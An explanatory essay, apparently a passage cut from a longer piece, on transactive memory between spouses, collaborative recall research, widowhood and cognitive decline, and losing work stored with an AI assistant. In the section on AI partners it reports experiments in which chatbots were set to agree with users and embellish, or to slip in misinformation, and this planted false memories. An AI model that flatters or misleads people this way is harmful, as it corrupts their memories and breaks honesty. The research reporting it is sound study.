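# Shared memory between people and AI assistants, and what is lost when the assistant goes

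## How do two people share one memory?

Transactive memory is a theory in social psychology about how people who live or work together divide up what they remember. One partner keeps track of the insurance, the other of the birthdays, and each asks the other when they need to know. Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel (1985), in *Cognitive Interdependence in Close Relationships*, developed the idea for couples. Researchers then applied it widely to organisations, and Barnier, Klein and Harris, in *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups*, later returned to couples, families and friends. Others have applied it to the internet. The theory also bears on AI assistants, which many people now use day after day for everyday or professional tasks.

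In AARP's *Suddenly Widowed*, a woman describes how her husband Benjamin tried to put his papers in order while in treatment for a deadly brain cancer. He put about a dozen passwords in one email and left it in their shared account, but never told her what he had called it. After his death, she spent weeks reading through the inbox before she found it under the label "numbers.rev". She never found the answers to his security questions (his first pet, his childhood best friend) and had to ask his brother. In Washingtonian's *Don’t Let Your Husband Take His Passwords to the Grave*, apparently the same woman writes that she and Benjamin had been married for 46 years and that he had set up the joint account. When she lost access to it and contacted the provider, the help desk kept addressing her as her husband.

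Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, lost two years of academic work that he had kept in ChatGPT (PC Gamer, *A professor lost two years of 'carefully structured academic work' in ChatGPT*). He had used it every day for emails, grant applications, course outlines, lectures and exams (unwire.hk, 2026). In August 2025 he switched off the setting that let OpenAI train its models on his data, to see whether the service would still work, and his project folders and conversations disappeared. He had copies of some of the material. Bucher complained that there had been no warning, but OpenAI disputed this and said that users see a confirmation prompt before they permanently delete a conversation. Krammer (2026), in *Your bot of choice is not a filing cabinet*, sympathised but thought the lesson was about how researchers look after their data.

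Benjamin's passwords still existed after he died, but his widow did not know where to look. Bucher knew exactly where his work had been, but it was gone, even though ChatGPT was still running. Despite this difference, both the widow and Bucher had relied on someone or something else to do part of their remembering, and they found out how much only afterwards. What a couple has when it shares a memory determines whether a person who has relied on an assistant for years stands to lose the same kinds of things as a person who loses a spouse.

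### Two heads and the talk between them

Wegner and colleagues described shared memory as a transactive memory system with two components. It combines the knowledge in each partner's own head with the communication that lets each draw on what the other knows. Without that communication, they are just two people who know different things. "Cognitive interdependence", the phrase in the chapter's title, is a broader term for how people in a close relationship rely on each other to remember, decide and plan.

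Psychologists usually split an individual's memory into encoding (taking something in), storage (keeping it) and retrieval (getting it back). The theory describes a pair's memory in the same three stages.

When a couple takes in new information, they also have to settle which of them will remember it. For example, a letter comes from the bank, one partner says "I'll deal with that", and the other stops paying attention. Couples also talk over what has happened to them, and the conversation may shape what each of them remembers as much as the event does.

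Memories are stored only inside the two individuals. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) compares the two people to computers with separate memories, which can share what they hold if each keeps a short, up-to-date directory of what is on the others. People do something similar when they learn in outline what a partner knows in detail.

The same paper describes how people fill the directory. With a stranger, they start with crude guesses based on sex and age. Partners then agree on who does what, and whoever takes on the bills becomes the one who knows about money. They also infer each other's expertise from clues, so a partner who likes the zoo probably knows something about animals. And they notice who had access to a piece of news. If one of them took the phone call about Saturday's party, the other will leave the details to that person.

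Some evidence suggests that couples do build such a directory. The 1991 study included 59 student couples who had been dating exclusively for at least three months. Each partner separately said which of them knew more about each of seven subjects, including food, history, spelling and television. On average, couples agreed on 5.5 of the seven. Pairs of strangers, guessing about a typical person of the opposite sex, agreed on 4.0, and chance alone would give 3.5. A couple can agree on the wrong expert, but agreement still matters a lot in deciding whom to ask and who should pay attention when something new comes up.

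Retrieval can be as simple as asking a question. In the 1991 paper's example, a person who doesn't know where the candles are can find them in a blackout by asking the partner who does. Wegner and colleagues were more interested in cases where neither partner has the answer ready. In their example, a guest asks Rudy where he and his wife, Lulu, got the stuffed goose on their mantelpiece. Rudy remembers that it was somewhere in British Columbia and shouts to Lulu for the name of the place. She comes in and says it was near Kelowna or Penticton, somewhere along the lake. Rudy then remembers that the area was full of fruit stands, which helps Lulu remember that the place was Peachland.

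The 1985 chapter's term for this is interactive cueing. Each remark prompts the other person's memory, and the two go back and forth until one of them reaches the answer. Lulu supplied the name, but she might never have remembered it if Rudy hadn't mentioned the fruit stands, so crediting the memory to her alone would be a mistake. *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples* reports that, on some tasks, older couples recall more together than apart.

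### Topics, details and locations

Wegner and colleagues distinguished three kinds of information to describe who holds what. Higher-order information is the topic, such as the fact that we have home insurance. Lower-order information is the detail under that topic, such as the name of the insurer, the policy number and the renewal date. Location information is knowing where a piece of knowledge is held, whether in someone's head, a drawer or an inbox, without knowing the piece itself. The person in the blackout doesn't know where the candles are, but has the location information because they know whom to ask.

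A couple's memory for a topic is differentiated when both partners know the topic and the location but only one of them holds the details. It is integrated when both hold the details and each knows that the other does. Most couples will have some of each. Take an imaginary pair, Ruth and Tom:

| Matter | What Ruth knows | What Tom knows | State of the shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home insurance | Insurer, policy number, renewal in March | That they have insurance and that Ruth sees to it | Differentiated |
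| Tap that shuts off the water | That there is one and that Tom can find it | Where it is and which way it turns | Differentiated |
| Their daughter's penicillin allergy | The details, and that Tom has them too | The details, and that Ruth has them too | Integrated |
| A small savings account | Everything; she opened it | Nothing, not even that it exists | Not shared at all |
| The good plumber's number | That Tom must have saved it | That Ruth must have saved it | Wrong location on both sides |

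The arrangement works fairly well while both are alive. Tom never has to think about insurance. A couple that divides up what to remember can remember more with less effort, because neither partner duplicates the other's work. The exception is the plumber's number, which is already lost because each of them left it to the other. They won't find out until they need a plumber.

If Ruth dies, Tom will still know about the allergy and how to turn off the water. He will know that the insurance exists and that Ruth knew the details, so he will at least look for them. Losing the savings account is worse, because he has no reason to look for it. Benjamin's widow was better placed than Tom is in either case. She knew that the passwords existed and which inbox they were in, but it still took her weeks to find them because she didn't know the name of one message.

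A couple saves effort because only one of them remembers each thing, and they risk losing it for the same reason. They could avoid the risk by telling each other everything, but they would lose most of the benefit of dividing the work.

### What the theory predicts when a partner goes

Wegner and colleagues expected five kinds of loss when a relationship ends. Most of the examples here are Ruth and Tom's.

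1. **Indecision without the partner's view.** People in a close relationship get used to reaching opinions together. Tom may have all the facts about a new car and still be unable to choose one, because he used to find out what he thought by hearing what Ruth thought.
2. **Loss of the details that only the partner held.** This is the policy number. A real case is that of Alice Stone Nakhimovsky, a 75-year-old retired professor in IBTimes UK's *I Didn't Even Know Our Bank Passwords*, who had no access to the financial accounts when her husband died unexpectedly.
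3. **Episodes that the survivor can no longer rebuild.** Some memories need both people's fragments. Rudy without Lulu stops at British Columbia.
4. **Weaker retrieval, because the partner was part of the setting.** People often remember better in surroundings like those in which they learned something. For someone long married, the other person is a large part of the surroundings, so even memories that belong wholly to the survivor may be harder to reach.
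5. **Failure to start storing what the partner used to store.** The insurer writes to say that the terms have changed. Tom glances at the letter and lets it go, as he has for thirty years. He has lost what Ruth knew, and for a while he goes on losing what she would have learned.

They also warned that a person may wrongly feel that they know something which only their partner knows. Tom could easily make this mistake, because he recognises the topic, has seen the envelopes, and has always been able to get the answer within a minute by calling up the stairs to Ruth. Nothing in ordinary life shows him whether he remembers the answer himself or only Ruth does.

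These predictions follow from the theory, and the 1985 chapter did not test them on people who had lost a partner. At the end of the 1991 paper, Wegner and colleagues were, if anything, more pessimistic. They expected the survivor to become the expert on everything the partner used to cover, and to handle new information on those subjects badly at first. In the confusion, the survivor might also get worse at remembering things in their own areas. A new partner might not help much at the start, because the new division of labour can clash with old habits. But every couple in that study was still together. The experiment showed that couples recalled less when the experimenter told them who should remember what, which is only indirect evidence about widowhood.

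Some of the predicted losses are also easier to repair than others. A folder of account numbers, kept where both partners can find it, would replace most of the missing details. Tom can learn to read the insurer's letters once he notices that nobody else is reading them. The fruit stands would be harder to replace, because a folder can't supply them at the right moment.

They also differ in how well they would test the theory. Grief alone can make a person indecisive and forgetful, so a widower who cannot choose a car is weak evidence. Memory gaps in the subjects the dead partner handled would be better evidence, because the theory predicts them. But the 1991 paper also allows for lapses in the survivor's own subjects, which weakens even that test.

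### How couples describe it

Most research on transactive memory has studied work teams, looking for specialisation (members know different things), credibility (they trust one another's knowledge) and coordination (they combine it smoothly). *I remember where the galaxies are* (2023) looked for the same three themes in what 39 older, long-married couples said about sharing the mental work of daily life, and found them all. Its full title quotes an example of specialisation, "I remember where the galaxies are and you remember where the stocks are". The couples also talked about where their specialities had come from and how ageing and cognitive decline had affected the arrangement.

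This is good evidence that the theory describes something couples recognise in their own lives, but weaker evidence for the details. That is because the researchers already had the three themes before they read the transcripts, and an interview can only reveal the sharing that people are aware of.

A closely related study suggests that this last limit matters more than it might seem. In *Ageing Together*, Harris, Sutton and colleagues (2022) gave a questionnaire to 58 couples aged 68 to 90, married for 50 years on average, and interviewed 48 of them about how they remembered things. On the questionnaire, relying on another person scored lowest of all the strategies, at 2.5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Physical aids such as diaries and lists scored highest, at 4.0. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that long-married people hardly rely on each other's memories.

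In the interviews, however, the 48 couples described 113 calendars, diaries and other aids, 43 of which at least one partner used through the other. Typically, a wife kept the diary and told her husband what was in it. Husbands benefited in this way from 30 of the aids, and wives from seven. Some couples split a single diary by subject, with the wife entering appointments and birthdays and the husband noting when the bills came in. One man explained his low scores by saying "I do not have to remember", since his wife knew all the children's telephone numbers.

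Harris and colleagues think the questionnaire missed this because its questions are about whether people ask someone to help them remember. In a long marriage, spouses mostly help each other remember without being asked. One wife said their system had "grown over the decades and we're not aware of what we do".

The imbalance between husbands and wives may not hold everywhere. In *What's on the Calendar This Week?*, Reese-Melancon, Turner and colleagues (2023) asked 118 married or cohabiting people, with an average age of 62, about their memory habits. Most said they worked with their partner to remember everyday things, but husbands and wives did not differ in the strategies they used on their own. In Harris and colleagues' Australian sample, which was about 13 years older on average, women used physical aids more and men relied more on other people.

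People who cannot say how much they rely on a partner cannot easily prepare to do without one. One husband in the Australian interviews first said he used no memory aids. He then remembered that his wife always carried a diary, and added that this was fine because they were always together.

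## Do people remember better together than alone?

The couples in those interviews assumed that two people remember better than one, and a pair does nearly always recall more than either person alone. A fairer comparison is whether two people recall more by working together than by working separately and pooling the results. Strangers usually do not, while for long-married couples it depends on what they are trying to remember and perhaps on how they talk while they do it.

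### How the experiment works

Psychologists test this with a standard experiment on collaborative recall. Everyone first studies the same material alone, usually a list of words. After a short break, some people write down what they remember on their own, and others recall the list in pairs or small groups. The researchers then compare each real group with a nominal group, which they form by pooling the answers of the same number of people who worked alone. A word that appears on more than one person's list counts once.

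Suppose Ruth and Tom each study a list. Ruth recalls 10 words and Tom recalls nine, and five of those words are on both lists. Their nominal score is:

10 + 9 − 5 = 14

If they then study a similar list and recall 12 words together, they have beaten Ruth's score but recalled two fewer words than they managed apart, which is called collaborative inhibition. If they had recalled 16, it would be collaborative facilitation. Ruth and Tom would probably think 12 was a good result, since each would have heard the other recall words they had forgotten, and they would see the shortfall only by comparing 12 with their nominal score.

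Inhibition is the usual result. Marion and Thorley (2016), in *A meta-analytic review of collaborative inhibition and postcollaborative memory*, pooled 75 results from 64 studies and found it to be robust. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring*, combined 185 results from studies of 19,492 people and found an average effect of d = 0.54, where d is the gap between nominal and real groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. When they corrected for studies that may have gone unpublished, the figure fell to 0.40, which might mean a loss of one or two words on a 24-word list.

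### Why strangers get in each other's way

The leading explanation is that people disrupt each other's methods of remembering. Someone trying to recall a list of cities might go through them in the order she visited them, while her partner goes through the alphabet. When they recall aloud together, each interrupts the other's sequence, and both have to use a less effective method. People in a nominal group don't have this problem because they recall alone.

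Marion and Thorley's results mostly fit this account. Inhibition was greater in larger groups, where more people can interrupt. It was also greater when the material didn't fall into categories, when people could speak in any order, and when they were strangers.

But disruption may not fully explain inhibition. If it did, inhibition should disappear when the tester sets the order, for example by showing people one word at a time and asking whether it was on the list. *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples* cites evidence that inhibition is strongest in free recall but still occurs in tests of this kind. Another possible explanation is retrieval inhibition, in which hearing some of the words makes the remaining ones harder to recall. Marion and Thorley found some results consistent with it, but Luo and colleagues found only one quantitative study that directly addressed it.

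These explanations predict different results when people later recall the words alone. If a partner only interrupts a person's method of remembering, the lost words should come back once the person is alone and can use that method again. But if hearing some words suppresses the others, the suppressed words may stay hard to recall.

Another explanation is that people try less hard in a group, or keep quiet for fear of being wrong. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which collaborative inhibition remained even after researchers raised the groups' motivation. Guynn (2024), in *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups*, describes a consensus that such social causes matter less than cognitive ones.

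### Are couples an exception?

In Luo and colleagues' analysis, the effect was largest for strangers (d = 0.75), followed by acquaintances (0.45), friends (0.18) and couples (−0.19). A negative number means that people remembered better together than apart. The figures for friends and couples did not differ reliably from zero. The couples' average comes from only nine results, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.69 to 0.31, so couples may do a good deal better together than apart, or slightly worse.

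Luo and colleagues think that couples and friends escape inhibition because they have a transactive memory system, which is plausible, but their data can't show it. Every couple in the analysis was a man and a woman, and opposite-sex pairs in general showed no inhibition (−0.11). Older people also showed none (−0.09), and much of the research on couples has studied older couples. Marriage, age and the mix of sexes may each explain part of the result, and there are too few studies to separate their effects.

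Wegner and colleagues' 1991 experiment with dating couples is often cited in this discussion, although the couples never recalled anything together. The researchers tested some people with their partner and others with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences without talking, four to a card, for 30 seconds a card. Every sentence had an underlined item from a category such as science, television or alcohol ("Midori is a Japanese melon liqueur"). The pairs expected a joint test, but after five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, each person wrote down the items separately. A pair's score, known as a nominal score, was the number of items that either of them recalled.

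Couples averaged 31.4 items and pairs of strangers 27.6. Since nobody had talked, the difference must have arisen during study, perhaps because each partner paid attention to the subjects they usually handled. The difference was modest, though, and only just statistically significant on a one-sided test.

The result reversed when the experimenter told each person which categories to remember. Strangers then averaged 30.1 items and couples only 23.8. Couples did worse mainly on items that the experimenter had assigned to the partner who already claimed to know more about them. People in couples recalled 17% of those items, against 28% for people paired with strangers. Wegner and colleagues had not predicted this and treated it as preliminary. They compared it to a tennis stroke that goes wrong when the player starts to analyse it. If they are right, couples can't expect even a sensible new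 plan for who remembers what to work at once.

The best evidence on couples who do recall together comes from *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples*. Barnier, Harris and two colleagues visited 39 Australian couples at home. The spouses were aged 68 to 90, and the couples had been married for an average of 49 years. In the first session, husband and wife worked in separate rooms. They heard a list of 24 words and tried to recall it, repeated this twice, and tried once more after 20 minutes. Each also had two minutes to name as many European countries as they could, and two minutes to name mutual friends. A friend counted only if they gave both a first name and a surname, and family didn't count.

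A week later, the couples did the same tasks together, with a new word list and four minutes instead of two for the countries and friends. These were the average scores:

| Task | Apart, pooled | Together | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list, first attempt | 13.8 | 11.9 | −1.9 |
| Word list, fourth attempt | 20.5 | 20.4 | −0.1 |
| European countries | 26.6 | 29.8 | +3.2 |
| Mutual friends | 30.9 | 47.6 | +16.8 |

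Couples married for half a century hindered each other's recall on their first attempt at the words, much as strangers do, but no longer did so by the fourth. They did better together at recalling countries and far better at recalling friends.

Some of this gain may come from the study's design. Partners in separate rooms both spend part of their two minutes on the same obvious answers, such as France and Germany. Together they say each answer once and have the rest of the four minutes for harder ones. That could explain the gain for countries but not for friends, because each person alone named about 19 friends. Even if no name had appeared on both lists, the couple would have had only about 38.

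Practice is harder to rule out. Every couple worked apart first and together second, and the questions about countries and friends were the same both times, so they had a week to think of more names. The word task was the only one with new material, and the only one on which couples gained nothing. When the researchers retested 32 of the couples about two years later, they still named 46 friends together, compared with the 34 they had pooled in the first session. The benefit of an extra week to think is unlikely to last that long, although by then they were doing the task for the third time.

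Other, smaller studies had similar results. In Barnier, Priddis and colleagues' *Reaping what they sow* (2014), 20 older couples gave more details of particular events together than alone, without straying off the subject any more. Twenty young couples showed no such gain, but they already gave plenty of detail alone. Joint recall may help most when people recall less detail alone.

### Which couples gain, and how they talk

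Some couples did worse together than apart. On the countries task, the average gain from working together was 3.2 countries with a standard deviation of 4.1, so perhaps a fifth of couples named fewer countries together. On every task except the first attempt at the words, the couples who gained most from working together also tended to gain most two years later, with correlations of about 0.5.

Neither the length of the marriage nor how close the partners said they felt predicted which couples would gain from remembering together. Couples who organised their recall did gain more on the friends task and on the first attempt at the words, but not on the countries. One spouse, for example, said, "Let's start with my work people and then we'll do yours". A stranger could suggest going through the alphabet but wouldn't know who the work people were. Strangers keep interrupting each other because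 each recalls the list in a different order, while spouses can sometimes agree on one.

*Features of successful and unsuccessful collaborative memory conversations in long-married couples* (Harris, Barnier and colleagues, 2019) looked at how 39 older couples talked during the countries and friends tasks. Couples did better when they gave each other cues, took up the cues they received and repeated what the other had said. Rudy and Lulu were doing this when the fruit stands led her to Peachland. They also did better when they kept going and said encouraging things about how well they were remembering. In couples who corrected each other and disagreed about method, one partner tended to do most of the talking, but these couples did not score lower.

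These are correlations, and people may be more encouraging because they are already recalling names quickly. Still, training may help. *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples* cites an experiment in which experienced pilots, who learn to communicate well as part of their job, showed facilitation when recalling information about flying. The same review describes older couples who did worse together on average, except for those who divided responsibility clearly and agreed on the division. This is the most direct support for the idea that a transactive memory system protects couples from inhibition.

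### What each person remembers afterwards

All of this measures what people can remember while they still have each other. For someone who may lose a partner, what they can recall alone after years of recalling together matters more. If remembering together made people lazy, they should do worse on their own.

*Post-collaborative benefits* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2024) combined 64 laboratory studies with 13,398 participants. People who had first recalled the material with others later recalled moderately more of it alone than people who had worked alone throughout. Recalling in a group can therefore improve each member's later memory, even though it lowers the group's joint score.

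Marion and Thorley's analysis suggests that re-exposure is part of the reason. When Tom forgets a word and Ruth says it, he has in effect studied it again. *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits across word lists* tested people alone five minutes, 48 hours or a week after a single session of recall, and found that the benefit to correct recall lasted the full week. Recalling in a group may also help people keep one set of memories apart from another. In *Downstream consequences of collaborative recall*, people recalled one list and then studied a second, similar one. Those who had recalled the first list in a group were less likely to mix its words into the second.

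These results are encouraging, but they apply only to part of what a couple shares. Everyone in these experiments studied the whole list, so a partner's remark reminded them of something they had once learned. In a differentiated memory, Tom never learned the policy number. He could learn it from Ruth, but she has no reason to mention it if she fills in the forms. Partners are probably better prepared to manage alone if they talk things over than if they quietly divide up the work.

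Talking about part of an experience can also make it harder for the listener to recall related parts that went unmentioned. Psychologists call this socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting, and it is retrieval inhibition carried over from one person to another. Ruth's favourite story about a holiday would help Tom remember the parts she tells, but it might make the rest harder for him to recall. The benefit that Gao and colleagues found is an average over everything people had studied, so people could still have remembered some of it less well.

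Partners often catch each other's mistakes. People in the study of word lists and prose made fewer errors when they recalled together than alone, presumably because someone objected. But if nobody objects, a mistake that one person states confidently can become part of what both remember.

None of this research followed a couple through a loss. In the study of 39 couples, the later sessions were joint, so they don't show how many friends a husband or wife could have named alone after years of naming them together. The nearest figure is from the start of the study, when each spouse named about 19 in two minutes. Two years later, the researchers could not retest four of the couples because one partner had died or developed a neurological illness.

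A replacement might not do as well. *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples* describes a guessing game in which people with weaker cognitive abilities did as well as people with stronger ones when they played with their spouse, but not with a stranger. It also cites a study in which people with Alzheimer's disease recalled more about their own lives when their spouse prompted them, which means they still had those memories but needed help to reach them.

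### When the partner is an AI system

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people show inhibition or facilitation when they recall things with an AI system. According to *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), researchers have also not yet shown how a transactive memory system between people and generative AI works in practice.

The usual experiment would not transfer easily to a person working with an AI assistant. An assistant that has the word list in its stored user memory can reproduce every word, so the nominal score would be the whole list and no pair could beat it. A better test would take the assistant away afterwards and compare what the person recalls alone with what people recall after first working with another person or by themselves.

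Most of the research so far has looked at mistakes. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Some people answered on a form, some to a chatbot that only read out the questions, and some to a chatbot running on a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with whatever people said and elaborate on it.

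On the five misleading points, people who had answered no questions beforehand showed false memories 10.8% of the time, compared with 21.6% after the form, 26.8% after the simple chatbot and 36.4% after the agreeable one. The form and the simple chatbot did not differ reliably, so a chat window alone seems to do little harm. The agreeable chatbot's agreement and embellishment probably made the difference. After a week, the figure for the agreeable chatbot was still about 37%, but it had risen to 20.4% among people who had answered no questions. The gap had narrowed mainly because that group's memories had got worse.

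In Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), 180 people read an article, and most then either read an AI-written summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chats mixed false points with true ones. People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and recalled the fewest true points. Hedrih (2026) points out in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the researchers tested people immediately, on an article with no personal importance to them. Each condition had only 36 people.

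Both teams set out to mislead people, so their figures don't measure how often an ordinary assistant plants a false memory. Neither team included a human partner who made the same mistakes. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong words before a memory test. People took up 77% of these errors, and the robot's influence was comparable to a human's. On that evidence, people may pick up errors from a machine about as easily as from each other. But Ruth was on the holiday and can object when Tom gets it wrong, whereas an assistant that knows about the holiday only from Tom has nothing to check his account against.

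Working with an AI system can also make it harder to remember who did what. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people came up with ideas and elaborated on them, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and later had to identify which work was theirs and which was the AI's. They were most accurate about who had elaborated on an idea when they had done both steps themselves or used AI for both. The estimated chance of a correct answer was 89% when they had used AI for both steps and about 80% when they had used it for only one. People who work with an assistant on everything from the first idea to the final draft may remember its role better than people who divide the work with it.

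A conversation with a machine can help memory as well. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, a 2025 study, witnesses who gave a first account to a chatbot remembered more in a full interview a week later than those who hadn't given one. The chatbot, ChatCharlie, asks simple questions in line with British police guidance and leaves the remembering to the witness. Some of the benefit may come from recalling an event soon after it happens, which a person could also do with a notebook.

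## Does the death of a partner damage the survivor's memory?

Widowhood is the closest thing researchers have to an experiment that removes half of a couple's shared memory. Several large surveys of ageing have tested people before and after a spouse's death, or compared widowed people with married ones. Widowed people tend to score slightly worse, though not everywhere, and the gap shrinks when researchers account for initial differences between the groups.

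There is almost no direct evidence on whether any of the gap comes from losing a partner's half of a shared memory. A widow may become forgetful because she is grieving, sleeping badly or seldom talking to anyone, even if she and her husband never divided the remembering between them.

### Do widowed people decline?

*Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples* cites an analysis of 15 studies, covering more than 812,000 people, in which married people had a 20% lower risk of dementia than widowed people and a 42% lower risk than people who had never married. People who never married have no spouse to lose, so bereavement can't be the only reason married people have a lower risk.

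Biddle, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Associations of Widowhood and β-Amyloid With Cognitive Decline*, looked for smaller changes in 257 healthy people from the Harvard Aging Brain Study, with an average age of 73.5. At four yearly visits, each person took four tests, including recalling a story and learning words with the help of cues. The researchers expressed the results in standard deviations and averaged them. Over three years, the average fell by 0.16 for widowed people and rose by 0.13 for married people, who may have improved because they heard the same story every year. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, social class, depression and other factors, widowed people's scores fell by 0.11 a year relative to married people's. Divorced, separated and never-married people did not differ reliably from married people.

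The team focused mainly on beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, often long before any symptoms. Among people with high levels of it, widowed people declined almost three times as fast as married people. But only seven of the study's 35 widowed participants had high levels, and 31 of the 35 were women. All 35 had lost their spouses before the study began, so the team could not compare their scores before and after the death.

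*The Association between Widowhood and Cognitive Function among Chinese Elderly People* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used survey data from a much larger sample of 5,872 people, who took a 30-point test of orientation, attention, arithmetic, recall and language up to four times between 2005 and 2014. Widowed people scored 0.44 points lower than married people after adjustment. The gap was 0.72 points for men and not statistically significant for women. More than half of the participants were already widowed in 2005, at an average age of almost 81, so much of the result comes from comparing widowed people with married people rather than the same people before and after a partner's death.

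In the Chinese survey, men widowed for five years or less were 0.6 points behind married men, and men widowed for more than 20 years were 1.4 points behind. This pattern is odd if the cause is a lost division of labour, because Tom should have the most trouble in the first months after Ruth's death, before he learns to read the insurer's letters.

The pattern for men was different in India. Muhammad, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between widowhood status/duration, depression, and cognitive function among community-dwelling Indians*, analysed cognitive tests of 30,639 people aged 60 or over. On a 43-point scale, men widowed within the past nine years scored 0.80 points lower than married men, and recently widowed women scored 0.55 points lower than married women. The difference was not significant among men widowed for longer, but it persisted among women. However, everyone took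 the tests only once, so a woman who had always scored badly would look the same as one whose score had just fallen.

A stronger design compares people with their own earlier scores. Cabaraban, Bordone and Weber (2025), in *Resource or crisis?*, did this for 32,089 men and 40,821 women aged 50 or over, from a survey of 27 European countries and Israel. Retired women recalled 0.55 fewer words, out of a possible 20, after their husbands died, and retired men recalled 0.44 fewer after their wives died. But people also get older between surveys, and once the researchers allowed for age, survey year and disability, neither change was statistically significant.

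Two groups still declined. Men who had a job when their wives died named fewer animals in a minute, and women who were homemakers recalled fewer words. Cabaraban and colleagues suggest that working men had to take on household tasks their wives used to do, and that widowhood can be especially hard on women whose husbands managed all the money. Both explanations resemble losing the knowledge a partner held for the couple, but the survey didn't record which partner had handled what. The results are also uncertain. About 40% of the "homemaker" category were unemployed, sick or disabled, and the men's decline was no longer significant after adjusting for depressive symptoms before the death.

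In the Australian interviews, husbands used their wives' diaries far more often than the reverse, so if losing shared memory harms the survivor, widowers might suffer more. Some studies fit this. In Japan, Kenjiro Kawaguchi and colleagues studied nearly 26,000 people, of whom 1,076 lost a spouse, and found a higher risk of dementia in widowed men but not in widowed women, according to Boston University's *Spousal Loss Linked to Higher Risk of Dementia, Mortality among Men*. But *Life after loss* (2026), which compared Americans' scores in the first two years of widowhood with their own scores when married, found no change in men, lower scores in women widowed in midlife, and higher scores in women widowed later in life.

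*Loss of a Spouse and Risk of Cognitive Decline*, a 2026 preprint, combined surveys of 18,551 people in six countries. Overall, widowed people had slightly poorer memory and executive function (planning and controlling one's own thinking) than other people, but in England their memory was slightly better. Losing a spouse may lead to a small decline on average, but it does not do so consistently.

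### Were they already different?

Widowed people differ from married people in ways that the death did not cause. They tend to be older and are more often women. Spouses also share habits. Smokers are more likely to be in poor health and, because they are more likely to be married to other smokers, to lose a spouse early.

In *Spousal bereavement and its effects on later life physical and cognitive capability* (2024), Strand, Håberg and colleagues tried to remove these differences. They studied 5,739 married people from Tromsø in Norway, aged 50 to 70 at the start. Over the next seven or eight years, 6.2% lost their spouse. At the end, the bereaved did worse on every kind of test, including grip strength. They recalled 6.2 words out of 12, compared with 6.6 for everyone else. On the digit symbol test, in which people have 90 seconds to copy the right symbol next to each number, they scored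 31.1, compared with 35.1.

The researchers then used propensity-score matching. They estimated each person's chance of losing a spouse during the study from their sex, age, education, health, smoking, blood pressure and mental distress at the start. They compared the bereaved with people who had had about the same chance but whose spouses were still alive. For example, two women of 66 might both smoke, have heart trouble and have left school early, but only one loses her husband. The other woman's score gives some idea of how the widow would have scored if her husband had lived.

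After matching, the gap in word recall was 0.13 words and no longer significant, and the differences in grip strength and finger-tapping speed had disappeared. The bereaved still scored 1.33 points lower on the digit symbol test. For about a third of the sample, the researchers also had digit symbol scores from before the death. When they matched people on these as well, the gap fell to 0.04 points, so those who lost a spouse had probably already been slower before the death.

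This is the best evidence against a lasting decline, but it doesn't rule one out. Only 94 bereaved people had earlier digit symbol scores, and the 95% confidence interval for their result runs from 1.83 points worse to 1.75 points better, which includes the original gap of 1.33. People were tested an average of 3.7 years after the death, so a widower who was forgetful for a year and then recovered would appear unaffected. The only memory test was immediate recall, and Strand and colleagues mention an Amsterdam study of older people that also tested delayed recall and did find an effect. Matching also can't correct for unmeasured differences.

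The result may also depend on the method. Strand and colleagues cite an Australian study that found no significant effect with matching, but a modest decline in memory and processing speed with a method that compares changes over time.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests measures the loss that Wegner and colleagues had in mind. If Ruth dies and a researcher reads Tom a list of ten words, he may recall as many as ever, because Ruth never helped him remember word lists. But he would have no idea when the home insurance was due for renewal. A survey could therefore find no decline in Tom's memory even if he couldn't find his own pension papers. If he did get worse at word lists, he would have lost an ability of his own, and losing Ruth's knowledge of the household paperwork wouldn't obviously explain that.

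So neither the Tromsø result nor the declines elsewhere are much evidence about whether widowed people lose a shared memory.

Two American studies test the shared-memory explanation a little more directly. Atkinson, Jester and Haley (2020), in *Spousal Caregiving and Cognitive Trajectories*, followed 2,013 people who were caring for a husband or wife, 364 of whom had a spouse with dementia. The carers' cognitive scores fell at a steady rate in the four years before their spouse died and faster in the four years after, whether or not the spouse had dementia. A spouse with dementia has usually stopped being a reliable memory partner well before they die. If losing that partner drove the decline, these carers should have declined earlier, with less of a change when their spouse died. This counts somewhat against the shared-memory explanation, although the tests again measured general cognition.

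*Spousal Loss and Cognitive Functioning* (Min and Song, 2020) compared 179 bereaved people with 179 others of the same age and sex. Bereavement carried a greater risk of cognitive decline for men and for people who had described their marriages as good. Happy couples may share more of their remembering, but they also have more to grieve for, so either the loss of shared memory or grief could explain this result.

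### The Aarhus study

One study asked bereaved people about shared memory. Harris, Brookman and O'Connor (2021), in *It's not who you lose, it's who you are*, used the Aarhus Bereavement Study, which recruited Danes shortly after their spouses died and also invited their adult children. The analysis covers 616 partners (average age 71) and 276 adult children (average age 46) who were still taking part 18 months after the death.

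Participants filled in a questionnaire about their grief two months after the death and again at 18 months. At 18 months, they also rated how far they and the dead person had relied on each other's knowledge, trusted it and worked together smoothly. They answered a further 13 questions about how often their memory failed in everyday life, such as when they had to check whether they had done something. They also chose between pairs of overlapping circles to show how much of their identity they had shared with the dead person before the loss, and how much they felt they shared now.

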